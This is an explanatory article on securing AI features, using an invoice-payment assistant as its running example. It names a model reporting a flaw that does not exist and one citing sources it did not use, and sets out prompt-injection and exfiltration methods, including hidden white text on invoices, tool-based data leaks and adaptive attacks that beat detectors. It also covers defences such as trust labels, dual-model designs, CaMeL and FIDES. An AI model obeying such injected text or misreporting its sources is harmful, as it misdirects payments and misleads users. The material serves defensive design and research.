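# Secure development of AI features: trust boundaries, grounding, memory validation, media validation and the use of more than one model

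## How untrusted content and model errors reach an AI feature

An AI feature is a part of a software product in which a language model reads content and then answers or acts, such as a help desk that answers from a company's manuals or an accounting tool that reads bills. Secure development means designing these features to limit the harm from hostile content, false content, the model's own mistakes and the model becoming unavailable. The field borrows much from ordinary software security, but language models lack one of its basic tools, a firm separation between the commands a program runs and the data it handles. Much of the field consists of ways to manage without that separation.

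### What goes into the model

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. The model itself keeps nothing between requests, so each request's input has to include whatever the model needs. The amount of text that fits is the model's context window.

For each request, the surrounding software assembles one long input. It usually begins with system instructions, in which the developer states what the feature is for and what it must not do, followed by the user's request. Someone other than the developer or user may have written the rest. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages that match the request. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* recommends this technique for keeping answers close to relevant material. Memory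 adds information that the feature stored in earlier sessions. The input also includes images and recordings, either directly, where the model accepts them, or as text that other software has extracted from them.

A model can only produce output. To do anything else, it must issue a tool call, which asks ordinary software to do something such as look up a record, send an email or make a payment. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. An agent is a system that repeats this loop, with the model choosing each next step. Google gives the example of an assistant that reads an email, summarises it and drafts a reply proposing a meeting time, and warns that every added connection of this kind gives attackers another way in.

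### Why the model cannot separate instructions from data

By the time the model runs, all of this is a single sequence of tokens. The developer can add labels that mark where an email starts and ends, but the labels are tokens too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers fixed that flaw with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database cannot treat the data as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks less likely by training the model to favour their instructions, marking the data and filtering out suspicious phrases, but David C doubts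 that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. The signals that controlled the switches travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new system, standard by the 1980s, stopped this by sending the commands over a separate channel. Language models have no separate channel for instructions, although researchers have proposed architectures that enforce that separation outside the model.

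The harm an attacker can do depends on which tools the model can call. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. He says the worst case is what an attacker could do with direct access to every one of those tools. If a business cannot accept the risk that remains after precautions, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

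### An invoice assistant

Consider a company that pays a few hundred suppliers and builds an assistant for its accounts clerk. A week's work runs like this:

1. The clerk asks the assistant to prepare the payments that are due.
2. Software fetches new messages from the suppliers' mailbox, with scanned invoices attached.
3. For each invoice, the model calls a tool that looks up the supplier's record. The record holds contact details and a bank account number, with contracts and past letters on file.
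4. Software adds what the assistant remembers about the supplier, for instance that it bills in euros.
5. The model proposes a payment, giving the payee, account number, amount and invoice reference.
6. The payment system holds the proposal until the clerk approves it, then sends the money.

The one outcome to prevent is a payment to the wrong account, because the company may never recover the money. It can correct a late payment or a clumsy reply.

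Untrusted content is any text, file or tool result that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written or altered. Almost everything the assistant reads fits this definition. Anyone can send an email to the mailbox, and a scan shows whatever its sender put on the page. The supplier record deserves more trust, but staff update it from letters, so a forged letter can change it. Memory holds what the model drew from earlier emails, so it is also untrusted, even though it looks like the company's own data.

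A trust boundary is a point where content passes from a less trusted source to a component that can act on it, so the content must be checked there. The assistant has at least four such boundaries: where mail and scans enter the model's input, where the model's notes enter memory, where a supplier's letter changes a record, and where a proposal enters the payment system. Money leaves only through the payment system, so that last boundary is the natural place for the strictest check.

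### Four ways it can fail

**It follows hostile instructions.** Prompt injection is text or media that makes a model follow instructions its developer and user did not give. The term dates from 2022, when the attacker was typically a user typing into a chatbot. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker needs no access to the chatbot. They placed instructions in material that someone else's model would later read, and called the attack indirect prompt injection. In one test, invisible text on a web page steered the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. The other routes they describe resemble the invoice assistant's inputs: emails, images, text that a user copies and pastes, and memory, from which a planted instruction can return in a later session. These demonstrations on products of early 2023 prove that the attack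 is possible, but they don't measure how often it succeeds against a current model.

An attacker might target the invoice assistant by adding a line of white type at the foot of an invoice, instructing the model to use a different account. An injection can also happen without malicious intent. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, gives an example in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in its risk list. A company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI, and an applicant who is unaware of it runs the advertisement through a model.

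**The assistant acts on false content.** A fraudster might send an invoice in a real supplier's name but with his own account number. The invoice contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them will not catch it. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not help, because the account number is data that the assistant is supposed to read. This fraud is older than language models, and a suspicious clerk would phone the supplier to check. An assistant needs to have such a check built in.

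**The model can make errors without an attacker.** It may read a smudged 3 as an 8, mix up two suppliers with similar names, or fill in a missing account number with a plausible one. When an agent's error in perceiving, reasoning or planning leads to a real change, Google calls it an accidental rogue action. In Google's example, an agent turns an email into a calendar entry with directions to the wrong address. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from Invicti, a company that sells security testing, gives a hypothetical example in which a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

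**Its model becomes unavailable or changes.** The provider may have an outage, withdraw a version or replace it. Google notes that models may need upgrading more often than ordinary software, that their performance declines as the world changes and their training data becomes outdated, and that a new version may not fit the system around it. An attacker can also cause an outage by sending requests that are easy to make but take a lot of computing to process. The harm to the company is mostly indirect. When the assistant is down, a clerk with forty invoices due may pay them by hand and skip the usual checks. After an update, the model may stop pointing out changed account numbers, and nobody will notice until they test it again.

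All of these problems except an outage can leave the same entry in the payment log, with a real supplier's name beside a wrong number. Telling them apart afterwards requires a record of what the model read and which tools it called. David C recommends logging enough to do this, potentially including the model's full input and output.

### How the profession ranks the risks

Security guidance took about three years to catch up with these failures. In December 2025 OWASP released a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 practitioners and researchers contributed, and reviewers included people from the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) includes a named incident for most entries. The entry on goal hijack uses EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts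 made an office assistant leak data.

In February 2026 Microsoft extended its Secure Development Lifecycle, the security practices its engineers follow when building software, to cover AI. Microsoft reasoned that AI systems mix data, tools and agents that older software kept in separate zones, and take in unsafe input through prompts, plugins, retrieved data, model updates, memory and outside services. The extension covers six areas: threat modelling, observability (being able to see what a system is doing), memory protection, agents' identities and permissions, model release, and safe shutdown. The announcement gave little detail about methods, but Microsoft promised practical guidance on each area in the following months.

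OWASP's list for applications built on large language models is older, and OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with OWASP, gives the ten entries in order. Beside the agentic list they run:

| No. | Language model applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
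| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
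| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Exploitation of human trust in agents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

The first list treats the model as a component inside an application, and the second treats it as an actor with tools and a memory. Both lists apply to the invoice assistant. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or freedom than its task requires, such as a tool that can edit supplier records when the assistant only has to read them. Hidden context exposure means that users may see the system instructions, so a developer should not put the payment system's password in them. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the numerical indexes used for retrieval and memory, which an attacker can exploit to plant or extract material.

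For the 2026 edition of its ranking, OWASP combined practitioners' votes, weighted at three-quarters, with incident records, weighted at one-quarter. Invicti reports that the records covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach public databases. That may well be right, though incident counts would also be low if injection were simply uncommon.

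Misinformation showed the opposite gap, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents. OWASP uses the word for any wrong or unsupported output that looks credible enough to influence a decision or an action. This includes errors that result when the assistant accepts the forged invoice or misreads the digit. A team that looked only at the top of the list would probably put most of its effort into hostile instructions and too little into misinformation.

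### Which control addresses which failure

No single control covers all four failures, and each has a gap that an attacker or plain bad luck can find.

| Control | What it addresses | Where it does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Hostile instructions | A forged invoice that contains no instruction |
| Tying each payment detail to an identified source | Invented details | A source that is itself false |
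| A check on what enters memory | Hostile or false content that would affect later sessions | An attack that succeeds in a single session |
| Checking scans and attachments | Hidden text, tampered files | A clean scan of a fraudulent invoice |
| A second model that reviews the first | Some inventions and misreadings | Mistakes that both models make |
| A substitute model and a manual procedure | An outage or a withdrawn model | False content, which the substitute will also read |
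| Ordinary software that compares the account number with the supplier's record | A wrong number, whatever its origin | A record that already holds the wrong number |

Comparing the account number with the record takes a few lines of code and no language model. This check stops a wrong number whether it came from a hidden instruction, a forged invoice or a misreading. The 2026 OWASP list, as quoted by Invicti, tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." David C likewise recommends putting more effort into safeguards like this check, which limit what the system can do, than into keeping hostile text away from the model.

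The comparison is reliable only if the record is correct. If a clerk changed the account last month because of a forged letter, the numbers match and the payment goes through. The company therefore has to confirm every change of account with the supplier before updating the record, using a phone number it already had and not the one in the letter.

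## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted content

Comparing an account number with the supplier's record protects one detail of one action. A feature with several tools needs a way to find every route by which outside text could cause harm, and ordinary software that blocks those routes even when the model follows hostile instructions. The method for doing both comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that labels data by origin and limits what data with each label may influence.

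### From a list of inputs to a list of permitted actions

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every input that reaches the model, including tool results, stored notes and anything the user pastes in.
2. Label each input by who could have written it, which is often a larger group than those who usually do.
3. List every tool call, with the worst harm it could do if an attacker chose it and filled in the details.
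4. Find each route from an untrusted input to a harmful call. Remove the route, or put a check on it that the model cannot skip.

A tool that only reads can still send private data out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that summarises email and can also open web pages. A malicious email gets the assistant to open a page on the attacker's site with the user's account number in the address, and the attacker reads the number from the request.

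### The lowest-trust rule

A model blends its inputs, so its outputs need labels as well. The rule is that a value derived from several inputs takes the lowest trust among them. If software or a model computes y from x₁ to xₙ, then

trust(y) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))

If every input is labelled either trusted or untrusted, a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* applies this rule to a prompt that combines the developer's text, a user's question and public product reviews. The answer deserves only as much trust as an anonymous reviewer. It remains untrusted when it is reused. If a model summarises a hostile review and the summary stays in the conversation, any model that later reads the conversation is also exposed to the reviewer's text.

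Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft describe a finer-grained version in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Each piece of data can carry a label listing who could have written it and who may read it. When software combines two pieces, the new label lists the possible writers of either piece, but only the readers allowed to see both. If the clerk and the finance director may read a contract, and the clerk and a supplier may read an email, only the clerk may read text that draws on both.

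Software can then check two things before it runs a tool call. If the call takes a harmful action, everything that went into the call must be trusted. If the call sends information out, every recipient must be a permitted reader. The check on readers limits what an injection can leak, but does not stop the injection by itself.

The rule is very restrictive for a language model. Software cannot tell exactly which words of the input shaped an output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. After the model has read one email from a stranger, everything it produces is untrusted, including its choice of the next tool. An ordinary agent under this rule is safe from many attacks but can do little work. Most of the designs below try to let the agent do more by controlling which model receives which text.

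### Labelling the invoice assistant

The first two steps of the procedure give this list:

| Input | Who could have written it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The developer | Trusted |
| The clerk's request | The clerk | Trusted, except for text pasted from elsewhere |
| Emails, attachments, text read from scans | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Account number in the supplier's record | Staff, after confirming it by phone | Trusted |
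| Letters and contracts on file | The supplier, or someone posing as one | Untrusted |
| The assistant's stored notes | The model, from earlier emails | Untrusted |

Suppose the company also wants the assistant to answer suppliers' questions by email. The tools then look like this:

| Tool call | Worst harm | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | Exposes confidential terms to the model | Allow, and restrict who may receive the result |
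| Propose a payment | Money goes to a thief | Account from the record only; clerk approves each payment |
| Email a supplier | Leaks another supplier's prices | Address from the record; only that supplier's data in the text |
| Edit a supplier's record | Every later payment goes astray | Do not give the assistant this tool |

If an invoice contains a line of white type naming a different account, the model may well propose the attacker's number. That number came partly from the scan, so it is untrusted whatever else went into it, and the payment tool does not accept an untrusted account. The simplest way to enforce this is to have the model pass the tool a supplier reference instead of an account number, and let the payment system look up the account. NCC Group gives the same advice about user IDs, which a trusted part of the system should supply without involving the model. The invoice can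 still affect which supplier the model picks, but only from the company's own list. Software should still compare the printed account number with the one on record, because a mismatch points to fraud or to a genuine change that someone has to confirm.

The amount is harder to secure because it has to come from the invoice, which is untrusted. Banning untrusted amounts would stop every payment, so the company has to allow them and require the clerk's approval.

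### One model plans and another reads

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a design in 2023 that uses two models. A privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how ordinary software, which they call the orchestrator, connects the two. For an invoice it would work like this:

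1. The privileged model reads the clerk's request and asks for the new invoices.
2. The orchestrator fetches an invoice, stores it under a name such as INVOICE_1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the amount in INVOICE_1. The orchestrator stores the answer as AMOUNT_1.
4. The privileged model proposes a payment of AMOUNT_1. The orchestrator fills in the actual figure when it makes the call.

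Text in the invoice cannot add a tool call or change which tool comes next, because the quarantined model that reads it cannot call tools. The text can still make that model return a wrong amount. The design also rules out tasks in which the next step depends on the text. For example, if a user asks an assistant to complete today's tasks from a to-do list, the privileged model needs the text of those tasks.

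Developers can recover some of these tasks by passing the trusted model only a narrow answer, such as yes or no, a number, or a choice from a fixed list, which leaves little room for an instruction. In a follow-up article, NCC Group recommends this method on condition that ordinary code checks the answer's form. A model doing that check could be manipulated by the same text.

The two models can be the same product running with two sets of permissions. NCC Group says that clients have successfully deployed this and related designs, though it bases this on experience and gives no measurements. It also warns that developers tend to leave the quarantined model's summary in the conversation after returning it to the user, so the privileged model reads it on the next turn. The software should put a placeholder there instead.

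### What AgentDojo measures

Most research on these designs uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. An agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, a bank, a travel service or the chat program Slack. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might want a summary of unread email forwarded to a team lead, while the attacker wants the calendar sent to an outside server. The benchmark places the attacker's text where outside text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email.

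After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated world to see whether the money moved or the email went out. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), this is more reliable than having a model judge the result, and the benchmark has grown to more than 900 pairs. The two main measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of user tasks completed, with or without an attack under way. Evaluating a defence requires both, because an agent that refuses everything blocks every attack but completes no user tasks.

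*AgentDojo* describes its benchmark's attacks as "relatively simple" and suggests adding stronger ones. A low attack success rate is therefore stronger evidence of security when the system's design also explains why attacks should fail than when the rate is the only evidence.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), starts from Willison's two models and deals with a gap in them. Even if the plan is fixed, an attacker may be able to change the data that goes into it, such as the address on an email that the user did want to send. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works:

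1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text when the program asks for them.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each call, a policy looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

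CaMeL prevents hostile text from altering the program and blocks values from reaching any tool whose policy forbids their tags. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. However, someone has to write the policies, and the program has to be written in advance to handle whatever the text may contain.

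Tags on data do not stop every leak. Dongol analyses an agent that sends an outsider a 1 or a 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is secret, so both pass the check. But if hostile text makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, the number sent reveals something about them. This applies to CaMeL's normal mode. A strict mode aims to prevent this leak by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

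*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises the more practical objection that features of Python make it hard to prove anything about a plan before running it. *CaMeLoT* addresses this by combining CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, to verify plans in advance.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES around the label rule. Unlike the strict two-model design, it hides only what it has to. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of what the planning model has already read. It replaces any less trusted field with a variable name and leaves the rest visible, so the planning model might see when an email arrived but not what it says.

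The planning model can get information from a hidden field by querying a quarantined model and specifying the form of the answer. The label records this form. A yes or no drawn from untrusted text carries one bit of influence, which a policy may allow even where it would block free text. Suppose a user wants the assistant to create a calendar event if any of the last three emails proposes a meeting. The planning model queries the quarantined model for a yes or no and receives only the yes. It then has the quarantined model extract the meeting details into a variable for the calendar tool.

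Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and repeated the tests five times. They inspected the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful and removed misjudged cases from the attack counts below. The other columns show the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
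|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Planner that never sees tool results | 0 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 57.4 | 38.1 |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. Average task completion over the four settings falls from about 84 per cent with the unprotected agent to 50 per cent with FIDES. Part of that loss comes from the model, which confused variable names and made needless calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under the same checks grew to 16 per cent. Current models probably do better still.

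A better model cannot recover the rest of the loss, because it comes from actions the policy is designed to block. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. When FIDES reads the file, the context becomes untrusted and the software blocks the payment. The invoice assistant's job is very similar, so it could not run on label checks alone and also needs trusted account numbers and a clerk's approval.

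The zeros also depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A company has no such list, and an attacker can use any field that it wrongly marks as trusted. The test shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right.

### Narrower designs

FIDES and CaMeL try to keep an agent fairly general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, and recommend building narrower ones. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns:

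| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the feature gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Anything not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned call | Steps that depend on what it finds |
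| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Distort the answer about its own document | Tasks that do not split up this way |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans and a quarantined one reads | Distort the extracted values | Plans that depend on the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading outside data (CaMeL's pattern) | Change the contents of a call | Tasks the model cannot program in advance |
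| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step | Answers that depend on the user's wording |

One of the paper's examples resembles the invoice assistant. An agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions in one file can make the agent send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can then at most be misclassified as an invoice, and its author could get the same result by sending a real one.

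A fixed plan gives weaker protection than it seems to if its tools are powerful. If the plan is to find and move files, hostile text can still lead the agent to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Costa and colleagues measured a simple, related pattern, in which the model chooses its tools at the start and software disables the others. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20, and ten of those 20 were in the banking setting. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which software checks the whole plan against fixed policies before running any of it.

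Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for quickly reviewing a design. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Because this is a design rule, it has no AgentDojo score.

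The invoice assistant has all three properties, since it reads strangers' mail, sees bank details and starts payments, so the clerk has to stay under this rule too. Removing one property would mean accepting mail only from verified senders, hiding the supplier records, or no longer letting the assistant start payments. Meta would also allow an agent with all three to start a new session with an empty context. This is safe only if nothing untrusted carries over. A summary of the old session's emails, for example, would still be untrusted under the lowest-trust rule.

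Meta says that the rule does not address the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It still makes sense to check permissions in combination. In Dongol's analysis, the email summariser leaks data only when it has both the mailbox and the web tool. A team that reviews each permission separately would approve both.

### When to withdraw a tool, and what to approve

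Dongol's work is the most formal of the 2026 successors. He compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if, for anything hostile text can extract from it, some input could extract the same information from the reference agent. For example, suppose an assistant sends the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. It is secure even if an injection triggers the reply, but not if the injection also makes it include a password reset code. Dongol used a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, to prove whether each of 25 small example agents is secure.

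The main theorem concerns fences, in which software withdraws tools from the agent. If the software withdraws every tool an injection could call, no later than the first read of untrusted content, and never returns them, the agent passes for practically any way the model might obey the injection. The theorem assumes that each injection makes one call and that the timing of the model's obedience does not depend on secrets. Withdrawing the tools after the read is too late because the injected call can come in between. Returning them later in the session is also unsafe because the injection is still in the context.

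A fence doesn't suit an assistant that has to act on what it reads, so the assistant needs approvals instead. Dongol shows that the form of the approval matters, because if the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injected call can go first and use up the approval. The software should tie the approval to the exact contents of the call. For the clerk, this means approving one payment to one account for one amount, and the software should cancel the approval if any of these changes. The proofs cover leaked data, not hijacked actions such as payments, but an injected call would be able to use up a payment approval in the same way.

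Approval also depends on the reviewer, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. A clerk with forty proposals to review will read the last ones less carefully, so the software checks should leave as little as possible to the reviewer.

### Detectors and trained resistance

Other defences leave the agent's structure unchanged. A detector, usually a smaller model, scans text for signs of injection. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it as data. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritise the developer's and user's instructions over any that appear in data. A team can add these methods to an existing product without giving up any kind of task. Costa and colleagues class them all as heuristic, meaning that they make attacks less likely to succeed but do not guarantee protection.

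Reported success rates for such defences have been misleading because researchers typically test them on known attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The attacks got past all twelve defences, including spotlighting. Dongol notes that the originally reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows about it.

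Even if a detector misses only one attempt in a hundred, an attacker who sends 200 different emails can expect two to get through. Those two emails should achieve little against the invoice assistant, because the payment tool still takes its account numbers from the record.

Detectors are still useful as one layer. Many attackers reuse known text without adapting it, and those who do adapt it have to fool the detector as well as the main model. A detector can also alert staff to an attempted attack, which a silent refusal by the payment tool does not, and catch some attacks that separation permits, such as text that spoils a summary. NCC Group compares detectors to web application firewalls, which filter suspicious traffic to a website but do not fix the site's flaws. A team can also put a guard model just before each tool call to judge the action, as in *StepGuard* (2026). *StepGuard* tests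 its guard on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks in which outside text sometimes contains helpful instructions. Such tasks are a fairer test of how much a defence hinders useful work, since an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail some of them.

The main drawback of a detector is false alarms. If it wrongly flags one invoice in a hundred, the clerk has a few extra to check each week, which is tolerable. Letting a detector raise trust is more dangerous. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted once a detector has passed it, but caution that this can weaken the guarantees. It is safer if a detector can hold an item or remove a permission but never grant one.

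### What separation does not stop

Trust labels follow data only inside the system. When a clerk types a new account number into a supplier's record, the software treats the number as trusted, even if the clerk copied it from a forged letter. That label is justified only if someone has phoned the supplier to confirm the number.

Even correct labels do not show whether a statement is true, so software can follow its policy and still produce a wrong result. In the plan-then-execute pattern, for example, hostile text in a calendar can change the schedule sent to the user's boss, although it cannot change the recipient. In FIDES, an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

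An invoice can lead to a wrong payment proposal even if it contains no hidden instruction. Suppose a real supplier bills €9,400 for work that the contract prices at €4,900. The privileged model never receives the text, the quarantined model extracts the figure correctly, and the account number comes from the record. The proposal still reaches the clerk with the wrong amount, although every label is correct.

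## Tying answers and actions to checkable sources

A clerk who compares the €9,400 invoice with the contract will see that the price is wrong. Grounding makes such comparisons routine by tying each statement or action of a model to an identified source that supports it. For an answer in words, the procedure has six steps:

1. Retrieve passages that bear on the question.
2. Decide whether they contain enough to answer it.
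3. Answer from the passages, or abstain and tell the user what is missing.
4. Split the answer into single claims, each with its own citation.
5. Test each claim against the passage it cites.
6. Block, repair or mark any claim that fails.

Actions need a stricter rule than answers, because even a small error in a detail such as an account number makes it wrong. Payments, emails and software installations should use details that exactly match an authoritative record.

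### Four properties of an answer

An answer with a citation can still be wrong in several ways, and a check for one of them may miss the others.

| Property | What it means | An answer that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| True | It matches the facts | The assistant gives a supplier's account number from a forged letter and cites the letter |
| Supported by the source | A retrieved document backs it | The assistant correctly names the city where a supplier has its head office, but no document mentions the city |
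| Correctly cited | The cited document is one that backs it | The assistant gives the right contract price but cites an email that only mentions the contract |
| Derived from the cited source | The model used that document to produce it | The assistant assumes the usual 30 days for payment, then cites a contract that happens to have the same term |

The forged letter is the most dangerous case for a payment. The letter supports the answer, and the model did take the number from it and cite it correctly, so the answer passes even a perfect grounding check. The company still has to confirm the number by phone.

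The assumed payment term of 30 days is harmless at first because it is correct. But if the supplier later negotiates a term of 14 days, the assistant may keep answering 30 days and citing the contract.

### Deciding whether to answer

Retrieval software returns the passages that best match a question, even when none of them contains the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain the information needed for a definite and plausible answer, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about his train trip from Paris to Marseille would make the information sufficient.

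A feature can apply this test while running because the test does not require knowing the right answer. It also does not require the passages to be true, so a forged letter is sufficient for a question about an account number. The test works better on the overpriced invoice. If the clerk asks what the company owes for the work, and retrieval returns both the invoice and the contract, the assistant should report that they conflict instead of picking a figure.

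Joren and colleagues tested several automatic judges on 115 difficult, human-labelled examples. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93 per cent of the time when its instructions included a worked example, and 87 per cent without one. An entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another, reached 83 per cent, but it also needed the correct answer as an input, which a working feature does not have. With so few examples, differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

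The researchers then looked at what models do with the passages. Adding passages improved overall accuracy, but it also made the models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decline is welcome, since the passages often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident.

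Abstaining whenever the judge finds the passages insufficient throws away correct answers, because the models were right on 35 to 62 per cent of such questions. Some of those answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model filled in a missing fact from its training, or the judge was mistaken. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the judge's verdict and the answering model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The feature abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Among the questions answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2 to 10 per cent, although on one dataset the verdict added nothing to one model's own estimate. Training models to answer "I don't know" was less reliable, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

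A correct guess is of little use to a clerk using the invoice assistant, because the clerk cannot check it against anything. The assistant should abstain from answering questions about prices, dates and payment terms whenever the passages are insufficient. If asked what a trade abbreviation means, it could answer from general knowledge and label the answer as such.

Models differ in how readily they abstain. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a web search tool and a set of difficult questions. GPT-4.1 declined to answer about 4 per cent of them and Claude 4.1 Opus about 27 per cent. A team that replaces one model with another should therefore retune its abstention threshold.

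### Whether the model used what it cites

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the document supports the statement and also influenced the model to produce it. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages. The opposite of a faithful citation is post-rationalisation, in which the model answers from its training and then looks for a document that seems to support the answer. Readers can't always tell the two apart from the text alone, because a faithful answer and a post-rationalised one can be identical.

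The researchers looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations:

1. The model answered questions from a standard set, using five Wikipedia passages for each.
2. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They appended the phrase to a different document, where it supported nothing.
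4. They ran the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document.

The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was a random one, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. The model often seems to have matched words instead of checking the document's claims about them.

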